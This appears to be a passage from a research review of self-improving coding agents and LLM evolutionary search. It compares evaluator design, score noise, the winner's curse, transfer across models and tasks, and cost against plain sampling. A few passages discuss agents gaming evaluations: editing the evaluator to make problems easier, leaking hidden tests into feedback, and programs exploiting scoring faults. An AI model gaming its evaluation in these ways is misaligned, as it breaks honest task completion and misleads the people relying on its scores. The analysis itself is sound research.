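A plateau is unsurprising when so much of the setup is fixed. The table shows which parts of five systems could change during the search.

| System | Tasks | Evaluator | Model weights | Parent selection |
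|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| DGM-H | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Editable in one side experiment |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Changed in one experiment | Partly evolves | Fixed | Fixed |

*Hyperagents* kept the evaluator, tasks and selection rule out of the agents' reach for safety, to prevent them from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. But fixing the tasks also fixes the goal of the search. The DGM paper suggests evolving the tasks along with the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

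### A better formulation beat a better search

Gideoni and colleagues used the uncertainty inequality, a mathematical problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, to measure the effect of one such limit. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain family of functions, the product A(f) · A(f̂) cannot fall below some constant C, whose exact value is unknown. The product for any function in the family is an upper bound on C, so the aim is to find a function that makes it as small as possible.

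In the formulation used for AlphaEvolve, f is a sum of four fixed polynomials multiplied by a bell curve:

f(x) = [a₀p₀(x) + a₁p₁(x) + a₂p₂(x) + a₃p₃(x)] · exp(−πx²).

The search chooses only the three coefficients that the conditions on f leave free. The best upper bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler sampling methods. Since all four reached the same value, it is probably about the best that this formulation allows.

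Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves. They allowed eight polynomials instead of four, which covers a larger set of functions, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget of $20 per method, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by the earlier search.

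Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. In Erdős's overlap problem, the goal is to find the best step function. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed only ten steps, all three methods stopped at 0.3824, while the best known value is 0.3809. Here too, the set of permitted solutions mattered more than the search method.

They conclude that current systems are open-ended only in a limited sense, because people still choose the search space. This seems right for the uncertainty inequality, where even a perfect program could only return numbers for the same four polynomials. The limit is weaker when the evaluator accepts a wider range of answers. In circle packing, for example, any valid arrangement of 26 circles is accepted, so a new formulation can make the search easier but can't add better solutions.

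The experiment also doesn't show that a person had to make the change. Adding more terms to a sum is a fairly ordinary idea, and a current model might well suggest it if the system let it edit the evaluator. Letting a model edit the evaluator would create a new risk, since a model that can change what counts as a valid answer can also make the problem easier without solving it.

### Letting agents choose the parents

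Letting agents rewrite the selection rule is safer, because a bad rule wastes edits but doesn't change any agent's score. In a side experiment for *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues started DGM-H with random parent selection and let the agents modify the rule. At each step, the newest agent in the archive chose the parents. The table shows average held-out scores on paper review and robot reward design over five runs. The first agent scored 0.030.

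| Selection rule | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

The editable rule came out between the other two, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Within the first few iterations of every run, the agents replaced random selection with a version of the upper confidence bound, a textbook method from 2002. It gives each agent a priority of

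score + c · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of children in the whole archive, n is the number that this agent has, and c sets how much to favour agents with few children. With c = 0.3 and N = 20, an agent that scores 0.50 and has no children gets a priority of 1.02. One that scores 0.80 and has nine children gets 0.97, so the weaker agent goes first.

Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents. Some also raised c by 40% when scores stopped varying. Zhang and colleagues think this growing complexity made the rules too sensitive, which would explain why the rules didn't beat the simpler hand-written one. The agents rediscovered a good idea that people already knew, as happened with the DGM's editing tool.

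DGM-H without an archive had median scores of 0.0 and 0.116 on the same two tasks, an average of about 0.06, while picking parents at random from an archive gave 0.428. The formatting fault in paper review exaggerates the gap, but having an archive still seems to matter much more than the method used to select parents from it.

In Hierarchical Self-Improvement, Zhou lets the model choose the parent directly. Before each round of edits, the model reads the history of earlier scaffolds and picks one to build on. It writes down why it picked that scaffold, what improvement it expects and what result would prove it wrong. Afterwards it can keep several of the new scaffolds, including ones that didn't score best. A higher level of the system can rewrite the instructions for all these choices, but the code that runs this level is frozen. The gains on text games came from the whole system, so they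 don't show how much parent selection contributed.

### Changing the evaluator during the search

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to get past a plateau by changing the evaluator as well. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, they evolve coding agents together with reviewer agents that judge the coders' work. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

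Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods because scores from different stages would not be comparable if the reviewers changed constantly.

1. During a period, one frozen reviewer grades all the coding agents' work, while the search develops possible replacements.
2. At the end, the program tests the current reviewer and the candidates on a fixed set of code changes that people accepted or rejected.
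3. If a candidate does better, it becomes the new reviewer.
4. The program then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the agents' ratings. It keeps the agents and all other scores.

The replacement test can also get harder over time. Work that the old reviewer accepted joins a pool of examples, and candidate replacements earn credit for rejecting it, which favours stricter reviewers.

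On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a search that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method and a fixed evaluator, running both with GPT-6 Astra. The two searches performed about equally at first. The search with the fixed evaluator then stopped finding better agents, while the one with evolving reviewers kept improving. The final agent from the search with evolving reviewers solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, and the final agent from the other search solved 75.0%. These percentages fit a test set of 28 tasks, in which case the lead is only two tasks. On Polyglot, the search with evolving reviewers had a smaller lead, 71.7% to 69.9%, but used fewer tokens.

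Some of the benefit may come from having a reviewer at all, since it gives the coding agents feedback besides the benchmark's tests. Working on two jobs at once could also help. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both coders and reviewers used, so an edit made for one could improve the other.

A separate experiment changed the tasks instead, using the robot reward design from *Hyperagents* with walking as the task during the search. After the first period, Iacob and colleagues put an obstacle in the robot's path and made it larger over time. On the held-out jumping task, all five searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. The average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365.

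People still set the direction in both experiments by choosing the obstacle and supplying the accepted and rejected code changes that the program uses to check each new reviewer. Iacob and colleagues keep the reviewer check fixed because coders and reviewers evaluated only against each other could drift towards work that reviewers accept but that fails in practice.

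## Noisy scores and transfer to new tasks and models

A search keeps or discards agents by comparing their scores, and each score is only an estimate of how good an agent is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Some of this variation remained at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output predictable.

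A search returns the agent with the best score, and a lucky agent is more likely to have the best score. The winning score therefore tends to overstate how well the agent performs, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Choosing an agent at random would avoid this bias, because good and bad luck would cancel out on average.

### Eighty equally good agents

As an illustration, suppose a search produces 80 agents that each truly solve 40% of tasks, and it scores each of them once on 60 tasks. The scores then have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is

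0.40 + 2.43 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) ≈ 0.55.

Suppose a search tests 80 agents on 60 tasks each, and every agent has a true success rate of 40%. The top score would be about 55% by chance, but the agent that got it would probably score about 40% on 60 new tasks. If the search used 200 tasks per agent, the top score would be about 48%.

This binomial model assumes that the agents have the same ability, that all tasks are equally hard, and that results are independent. In practice, agents differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none can, add no noise. The bias in the DGM's SWE-bench run was therefore probably below 15 points, and luck alone could not explain a rise from 20% to 50%.

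The Polyglot run gives a better idea of the bias in practice. The DGM's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search but only 30.7% on all 225. The first agent, which had not been selected, scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set does not seem to have been easier. If the best agent solved the same 19 of those 50 exercises again, it solved only 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%, which is still about twice the first agent's score.

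Chance can inflate an agent's score in two ways. The agent may happen to do well in one run, which more runs on the same tasks would reveal. The tasks may also happen to suit the agent, and only testing it on new tasks can show this.

### Lucky scores inside a search

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias directly by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. The final score on the selection set overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions per task by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

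Their model of the process shows why small sets do so badly. If s is the spread in the true quality of the new versions and e is the typical size of the measurement error, the share of the winner's lead over its generation's average that is real is

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

If the versions truly differ by about 3 points and the error is about 6 points, h² is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. A winner that scores 7 points above average is then truly better by only about 1.4 points. In the experiments with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real.

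A lucky score also makes it harder for the search to accept later candidates, because they have to beat it. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search in which the program rejected eight candidates in a row after one lucky result, all within the margin of noise. The remedy was to measure each accepted scaffold again before judging the next candidate. In another search, three accepted scaffolds had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the program chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. The new scores were about 3 points lower on average, but they showed a steady improvement that was not visible in the original scores.

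In Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter rules for accepting edits did not reliably produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. Larger selection sets improved the final result on only one of the two main tasks. The noise therefore distorts the reported gain more clearly than it harms the search. To correct the reported gain, Hu and Tang score the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removes the bias on average, though a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

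Prompt optimizers have the same problem. With 16 validation questions, validation scores overstated GEPA's gain by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2's by as much as 7.

### How the DGM divides its tests

Testing every agent on many tasks would reduce the noise, but it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, testing 80 agents on 200 tasks each would cost about $93,000, while their whole run cost about $22,000. The DGM therefore tests in stages and spends the most on agents that scored well in earlier stages. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score for an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks, under the same binomial model.

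| Total tasks | Which agents get this far on SWE-bench | Noise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every new agent | 15.5 points |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | 6.3 points |
| 200 | Those that score over 40% on the 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two | 3.5 points |

Staging reduces the winner's curse without removing it, because the final score still includes the 60 tasks that got the agent promoted. For example, an agent with a true solve rate of 40% might get lucky and solve 30 of the first 60 tasks. If it then solves 56 of the next 140, its combined score is 86 out of 200, or 43%. Counting only the 140 new tasks would give the correct 40%.

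An early stage can also reject good agents. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than four of the first ten exercises to reach the larger set of 50. If those ten were of average difficulty, an agent as good as the eventual winner, which scored 30.7%, would fail this test about five times in six.

The score also depends on which tasks were chosen. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks all come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. The next 140 add only one more, the astronomy library Astropy. The score of 50.0% therefore covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters of the tasks are from Django.

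The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine test agents on one task at a time, so some agents have very few results when the search ends. In the Polyglot experiments by Liu and colleagues, all four searches contained an agent that had passed every test it had taken, but some of these agents had taken only two. The program instead returned agents with more test results. This table compares the chosen agents' results during the search with their later scores on the fixed set of about 60 exercises.

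| Search | Passed during the search | Later score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 91% of 35 tests | 93.2 |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | 84% of 50 tests | 79.7 |
| Without cross-lineage hybridization | 88% of 16 tests | 74.6 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 71% of 14 tests | 77.9 |

Two of the four agents did better after the search than during it, so this cautious choice seems to avoid most of the bias. The largest drop, 13 points, was for an agent chosen after only 16 tests. Some of the difference between the full system and its reduced versions may therefore come from which agent the program happened to return.

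### A majority vote beat the searched scaffolds

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether automated searches could design a good scaffold for AIME, a maths competition with 30 questions a year. The searches used the 2024 questions, and the final test used the 2025 questions. To answer each question, a scaffold could call GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, up to ten times.

The comparison included Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, which asks a model for many fresh scaffolds and keeps the best. It also included a simple hand-made scaffold that asks the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

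Each search scored its scaffolds on three runs through the 2024 questions, for 90 answers in total. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions, where they all did worse than the majority vote. The majority vote's accuracy fell by only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part of the scaffolds' drop.

With three runs, independent sampling also seemed to beat ShinkaEvolve. When Gideoni and colleagues then tested the same scaffolds ten times, the scores on the 2024 questions were lower than the searches had reported, and the difference between the two methods disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

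They recommend the following:

- **Test in two stages.** Score every scaffold cheaply, then retest the top fifth with more runs. They estimate that this costs half as much as using the larger test for every scaffold.
- **Use a larger final test.** Collect at least 300 answers, which means ten runs for a test with 30 questions, and give 95% confidence intervals.
- **Compare whole runs.** Choose the scaffold with the highest "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of it beats one run of each rival.

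The last recommendation guards against scaffolds that score very high only occasionally. In Gideoni and colleagues' example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the rest of the time. Which is better depends on the user, since the second scores lower in nine runs out of ten but has a higher average, 20.8%, and so gives more correct answers in the long run.

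With two-stage testing and this comparison, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any earlier search had. The scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a modest result because a person can program such a vote in a few lines. AIME also suits voting, because every answer is a single number and the program only has to count matches. Votes on software repairs are harder to count, since two correct repairs can look quite different.

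Testing a scaffold once on 300 different questions is better than testing it ten times on the same 30. Repeating the test reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but a scaffold that happens to suit those 30 questions keeps that advantage in every run.

### Hidden tests in the DGM's feedback

A score can also be too high because information about the answers gets into the search. The DGM gave its diagnosing model, o1, the hidden tests for each failed task, so o1 could in principle have proposed a change that made the agent produce the expected answer.

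Zhang and colleagues reply that they found no memorized solutions in the logs or edits. They add that many of the improvements helped with other models and tasks, where a stored answer would be of little use.

This is good evidence against hard-coded answers, which are easy to spot in an edit, but weaker evidence against subtler leakage. If o1 repeatedly saw what Django's tests check, its requests could gradually fit the agent to Django's conventions, even though each edit looked like sensible general advice. The results with other models don't rule this out because those models were tested on the same 200 tasks.

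Later work separates the search from the final test more cleanly. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no private tests or test results during the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses only 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks for the search and keeps the other 450 for the final test.

### Transfer to other models

A higher score can mean that the scaffold has improved in general, or only that the search has found what works on the tasks used for scoring, a distinction Wang and colleagues make in their study of scaffold evolution. One way to tell which has happened is to test the scaffold in a setting the search never used.

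In the next table, the tasks are from the benchmark that guided the search, but a different model runs the agent. Scores are percentages.

| Search and its model | New model | Tasks | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 200 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| DGM on Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 225 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
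| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 225 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, same setup | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 45.0 | 70.0 |

Zhang and colleagues present both sets of DGM results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points while the model used in the search gained 30. The Polyglot results hardly support it, because a gain of about 1.2 points amounts to only about three exercises.

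The two benchmarks require different things from a scaffold. SWE-bench tasks involve changing a few lines in large existing files, but the DGM's first agent could only overwrite whole files. With that agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved slightly fewer tasks than its predecessor, which suggests that the tool limited its performance. A Polyglot exercise mostly means writing one new file, so overwriting is enough. The Polyglot search may have mainly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

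The DeepSeek results fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the smaller Flash model with the first scaffold but better with both evolved ones. Liu and colleagues also ran their evolved Polyglot scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reached 96.9% on all 225 exercises. Without the first scaffold's score for that model, this result doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

### Transfer to other tasks

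Here the model stays the same, but the tasks come from a benchmark that the search had not used.

| Search | New benchmark | Tasks | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 225 | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| DGM on Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 200 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 60 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 41.7 | 55.0 |
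| Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 60 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 41.7 | 43.3 |

The best result is in the table's first row, where the DGM agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent evolved on Polyglot. Better tools for viewing and editing files are useful on both benchmarks. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only nine tasks out of 200 on SWE-bench, which could be luck.

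With 60 tasks per benchmark, percentages make small differences look large. On SWE-bench Pro, the first agent solved 10 tasks, the Mendel agent 16 and the Huxley agent 8. A loss of two tasks is weak evidence that the Huxley scaffold hurt performance. The Mendel agent's gain on either benchmark alone could also be due to chance. Across both benchmarks, it solved 49 of 120 tasks and the first agent solved 35, which is more convincing but still not conclusive.

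The Mendel scaffold's design gives another reason to expect some transfer. It differs from the first agent in three edits. The agent is now told to read the existing code and tests before writing anything, it must list the exact function names, inputs and error messages that the tests expect, and the scaffold runs the available tests and lets the agent repair its code up to five times. None of these edits is specific to one programming language, and the agent did about equally well in all six Polyglot languages. But the scaffold relies on tests that the agent can see, and the tests that grade each SWE-bench task are hidden. That may be why the gain was 42 points on Polyglot but only 10 to 13 on the two new benchmarks.

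Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer between programming languages by running the DGM only on Polyglot's Python exercises and then trying the resulting agent on the other languages. It did somewhat worse there than an agent evolved on all the languages, but much better than the initial agent.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. In the comparison with ELITE, the DGM gained nearly 27 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided its search but lost about a point on each of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, where the first agent was already fairly strong.

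### Whether stronger models still need evolved scaffolds

Most of the large gains came from scaffolds that began with an obvious fault or a weak model. Current models can do well with very little scaffolding. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with only a command line, which leaves an evolved scaffold at most three points to gain.

Several studies from 2026 find that weaker models benefit more. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness improved Claude Haiku 4.5 more than the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) finds the same pattern in several papers on agents that build libraries of reusable instructions. It treats the pattern only as a hypothesis, because the papers used different scaffolds and measured gains differently.

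Very weak models may not benefit much either, because they may be unable to follow the improved scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tests many models with scaffolds that other models had evolved. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the mid-range model GPT-OSS-120B gained the most, at 7.0 points, and both weaker and stronger models gained less. The pattern was less regular on SkillsBench, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points from a starting score of 5.8%, while Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 from 4.7%. These gains are for the best of three evolved scaffolds for each model, so the winner's curse probably inflates them too.

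Mid-sized models can still improve on tasks that were not used in the search. *Raven* (2026) reports that evolved scaffolds for Qwen3.6-27B raised scores on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks tested, which covered coding, maths, web research and professional work. Six of the seven gains met the study's test for a reliable improvement. The edits fixed faults such as using up the reasoning budget or giving a final answer too early.

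The evidence for the strongest models is mixed. Wang and colleagues gained at most two points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) notes that their evolved scaffolds beat a search baseline on long games. ELITE's gain with Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Pro was larger, but it was only seven more tasks out of 60 in a single run.

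A strong model may still need help in an unfamiliar environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests a small change to an agent's prompt, called stop-and-report, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer wrote the change, so the results don't show whether a search would have found it. On two sets of interactive environments, the change raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 configurations and in seven of eight AGI Maze comparisons, but it also raised the cost. On the more familiar Terminal-Bench, the effects were small and mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the information and tools to work out a more detailed procedure itself, but an agent still had an advantage when its developers supplied one.

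## Evolution compared with plain sampling at equal cost

A search that calls a model thousands of times will find some good programs even if the model never sees an earlier attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain score, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of reaching it at least once, and 6,000 have a 99.8% chance. To show that evolution helps, an evolutionary search has to beat independent attempts at the same total cost.

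### Two controls without ranking

The simplest control is independent sampling, which keeps the best of many fresh answers to the same request.

Gideoni and colleagues add a second control, sequential sampling, which unlike the first shows the model its earlier programs. The model writes a batch of programs, and the next prompt includes a random few of those that ran without crashing. This repeats for a few generations, and then the search can restart from scratch. Scores are used only to make the final choice, so a weak program is as likely to appear in the prompt as a strong one.

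The two controls, independent and sequential sampling, help separate the effect of showing the model earlier programs from the effect of choosing those programs by score. If sequential sampling beats independent sampling, showing the model earlier programs helps. If evolution then beats sequential sampling, the added benefit comes from choosing programs by score or from some other part of the system.

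### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

Gideoni and colleagues compared both controls with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 on model calls per method and problem. They list AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
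| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
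| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost to it on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which is too few to say that sequential sampling is better. The results show that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brought no clear advantage at this budget.

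The comparison seems reasonably fair to ShinkaEvolve. Robert Lange, one of its developers, helped with the runs, and all methods received the same prompts. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as varying the sizes of the circles and using a standard optimizer, and giving these to only one method would bias the comparison. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

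None of the $20 searches came near AlphaEvolve's 593 on the sphere problem, so results from a small budget can understate what a longer search would achieve. Changing the formulation of the uncertainty inequality helped every method more than the choice of search did.

The controls also did well on other kinds of task. With 50 programs per method, each control beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from programming contests. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for machine learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling did so on only two. In the agent-design test, a simple majority vote beat the scaffolds from all the standard searches.

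### What one proposal costs

Most studies that compare evolution with independent sampling give both the same number of proposals (candidate programs). In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of those proposals. They used GPT-5 mini on five tasks: circle packing, the Heilbronn problem, and three systems tasks (scheduling work for language model servers, sending data between cloud regions, and scheduling database transactions).

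The comparison covered three evolutionary methods. OpenEvolve uses islands and an archive, EvoX also evolves its rule for picking parents, and AdaEvolve adjusts its search as it goes. Each method had 40 runs of 200 proposals on each of five tasks, for 600 runs in all. The control was a pool of 8,000 fresh programs per task.

Evolutionary methods used an average of 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal, depending on the method and task. Generating a fresh program used 4,100 to 6,000, about a sixth as many. Evolution used more because its prompts contain the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, while a fresh request contains only the task. Some methods also make extra calls to steer the search, which do not count as proposals.

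On the Heilbronn problem, for example, a fresh program takes roughly 4,100 tokens, so the pool of 8,000 programs takes about 33 million.

| Method | Tokens per proposal | Proposals for 33 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | about 4,100 | about 8,000 |
| OpenEvolve | 17,990 | about 1,830 |
| EvoX | 22,265 | about 1,480 |
| AdaEvolve | 34,121 | about 970 |

If a study gave EvoX and independent sampling 1,480 proposals each, EvoX would use 33 million tokens and independent sampling about 6 million. Token use also varies among evolutionary methods. For the same number of proposals, AdaEvolve uses 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve.

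### The result at equal tokens

Oved and colleagues then removed programs that had exploited faults in the scoring and compared evolution with independent sampling using the same number of tokens for each. The table shows evolution's lead as a range across the three methods.

| Task | Lead at equal proposals | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloud data transfer | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
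| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Language model servers | 0% | 0% |

Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings and was slightly behind in one. The other three pairings were all on the Heilbronn problem.

Comparing the methods at equal token use instead of equal numbers of proposals reduced evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%, a smaller change than the title suggests. Independent sampling got about six times as many attempts but gained little from them because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of its pool added nothing on circle packing and less than 4% on every other task.

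A small percentage can also be a large difference in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by 0.07%. If the best evolved packing in this test had a total radius of about 2.63, a 4% lead means the best fresh program reached about 2.53. A grid of 25 equal circles with a small one in a gap does about as well. For someone trying to set a record, independent sampling with GPT-5 mini was no substitute for evolution on this problem. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 by independent sampling, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be better at writing a complete optimizer in one attempt.

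### Why the Heilbronn problem rewards editing

The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest of the 165 triangles they form is as large as possible. Each point belongs to 45 of those triangles, so moving one point to enlarge the smallest triangle also changes 44 others. Good layouts come from many small corrections that fit together, because any one move may make another triangle the new smallest.

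Oved and colleagues attribute the large lead to the problem's long path of improvements, which means that editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, a fresh program is almost as good as an edited one and much cheaper.

An invented example shows when editing is worth its higher cost. Suppose a top score requires several separate improvements, and each call has a one-in-ten chance of getting any given improvement right. A fresh program has to get them all right at once, while an editing search keeps each improvement it finds and moves on to the next. One edit costs as much as six fresh programs. The table gives the average cost of reaching the top score, measured in fresh programs.

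| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 240 |

Editing earlier candidates does worse than plain sampling when a solution needs only a few successive improvements, but much better when it needs many. A better model makes plain sampling more competitive, since it can get several improvements right in one call.

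The nine-problem comparison partly fits this account. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling scored lowest, at 0.0334, but sequential sampling, which never ranks programs, scored highest, at 0.0365. Seeing earlier programs may therefore have mattered more than selecting the best of them, though these are single results.

### How far the result extends

The token budget in Oved and colleagues' study favoured independent sampling. They stopped each comparison when their pool of independently sampled programs ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, which covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. The evolutionary scores were still rising at that point, so evolution's leads are probably bigger at larger budgets.

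The comparison also covers only five tasks, and the results depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, it led by 30% on average at equal tokens, and by 53% to 59% on cloud data transfer, where there had been almost no difference with GPT-5 mini. This seriously limits the claim that evolution's advantage largely vanishes, since it did so with only one model on four tasks.

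In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), evolution also found a setting that fresh programs missed. The programs divide a mobile network's capacity among users, and when a user's signal is too weak for the promised speed, they should give that user's capacity to others. Many fresh programs included such a rule, but none set the signal threshold correctly, an error that test results can help correct. The best of 144 fresh programs scored 0.9054, below the 0.9300 of a fixed division, while an evolved program scored 0.9398. However, the comparison did not control for the number of tokens each method used.

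### Keeping only the best program

A simple method between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system may capture most of the benefit of evolution. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps only the best program so far, with no archive or crossover. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

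Using a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, with 512 edits per round, Hill Sampling reached a circle-packing total of 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The run took 14 rounds, or 7,168 model responses, and under five hours on eight GPUs. Hill Sampling also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's overlap problem, where lower is better, scoring 0.380898 against 0.380923. On sums and differences of sets, it reached only 1.1095 against AlphaEvolve's 1.1584, and simpler sampling did equally well. Hill Sampling had the advantage of coming later, since its prompts stated AlphaEvolve's results as targets.

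The control in this study repeatedly edited the original program. Hill Sampling clearly beat it on circle packing, which suggests that moving on to better programs helps. Beck and colleagues gave each method the same number of responses rather than tokens, but this should matter less here because both prompts contain one program. On Erdős's problem, they also tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, and running separate subpopulations, but none improved the results.

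Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested such additions on a much larger scale. They compared 30 search methods on three mathematical problems with four models, using 3.1 million model responses in total. Their baseline was close to Hill Sampling because it always edits the best program so far.

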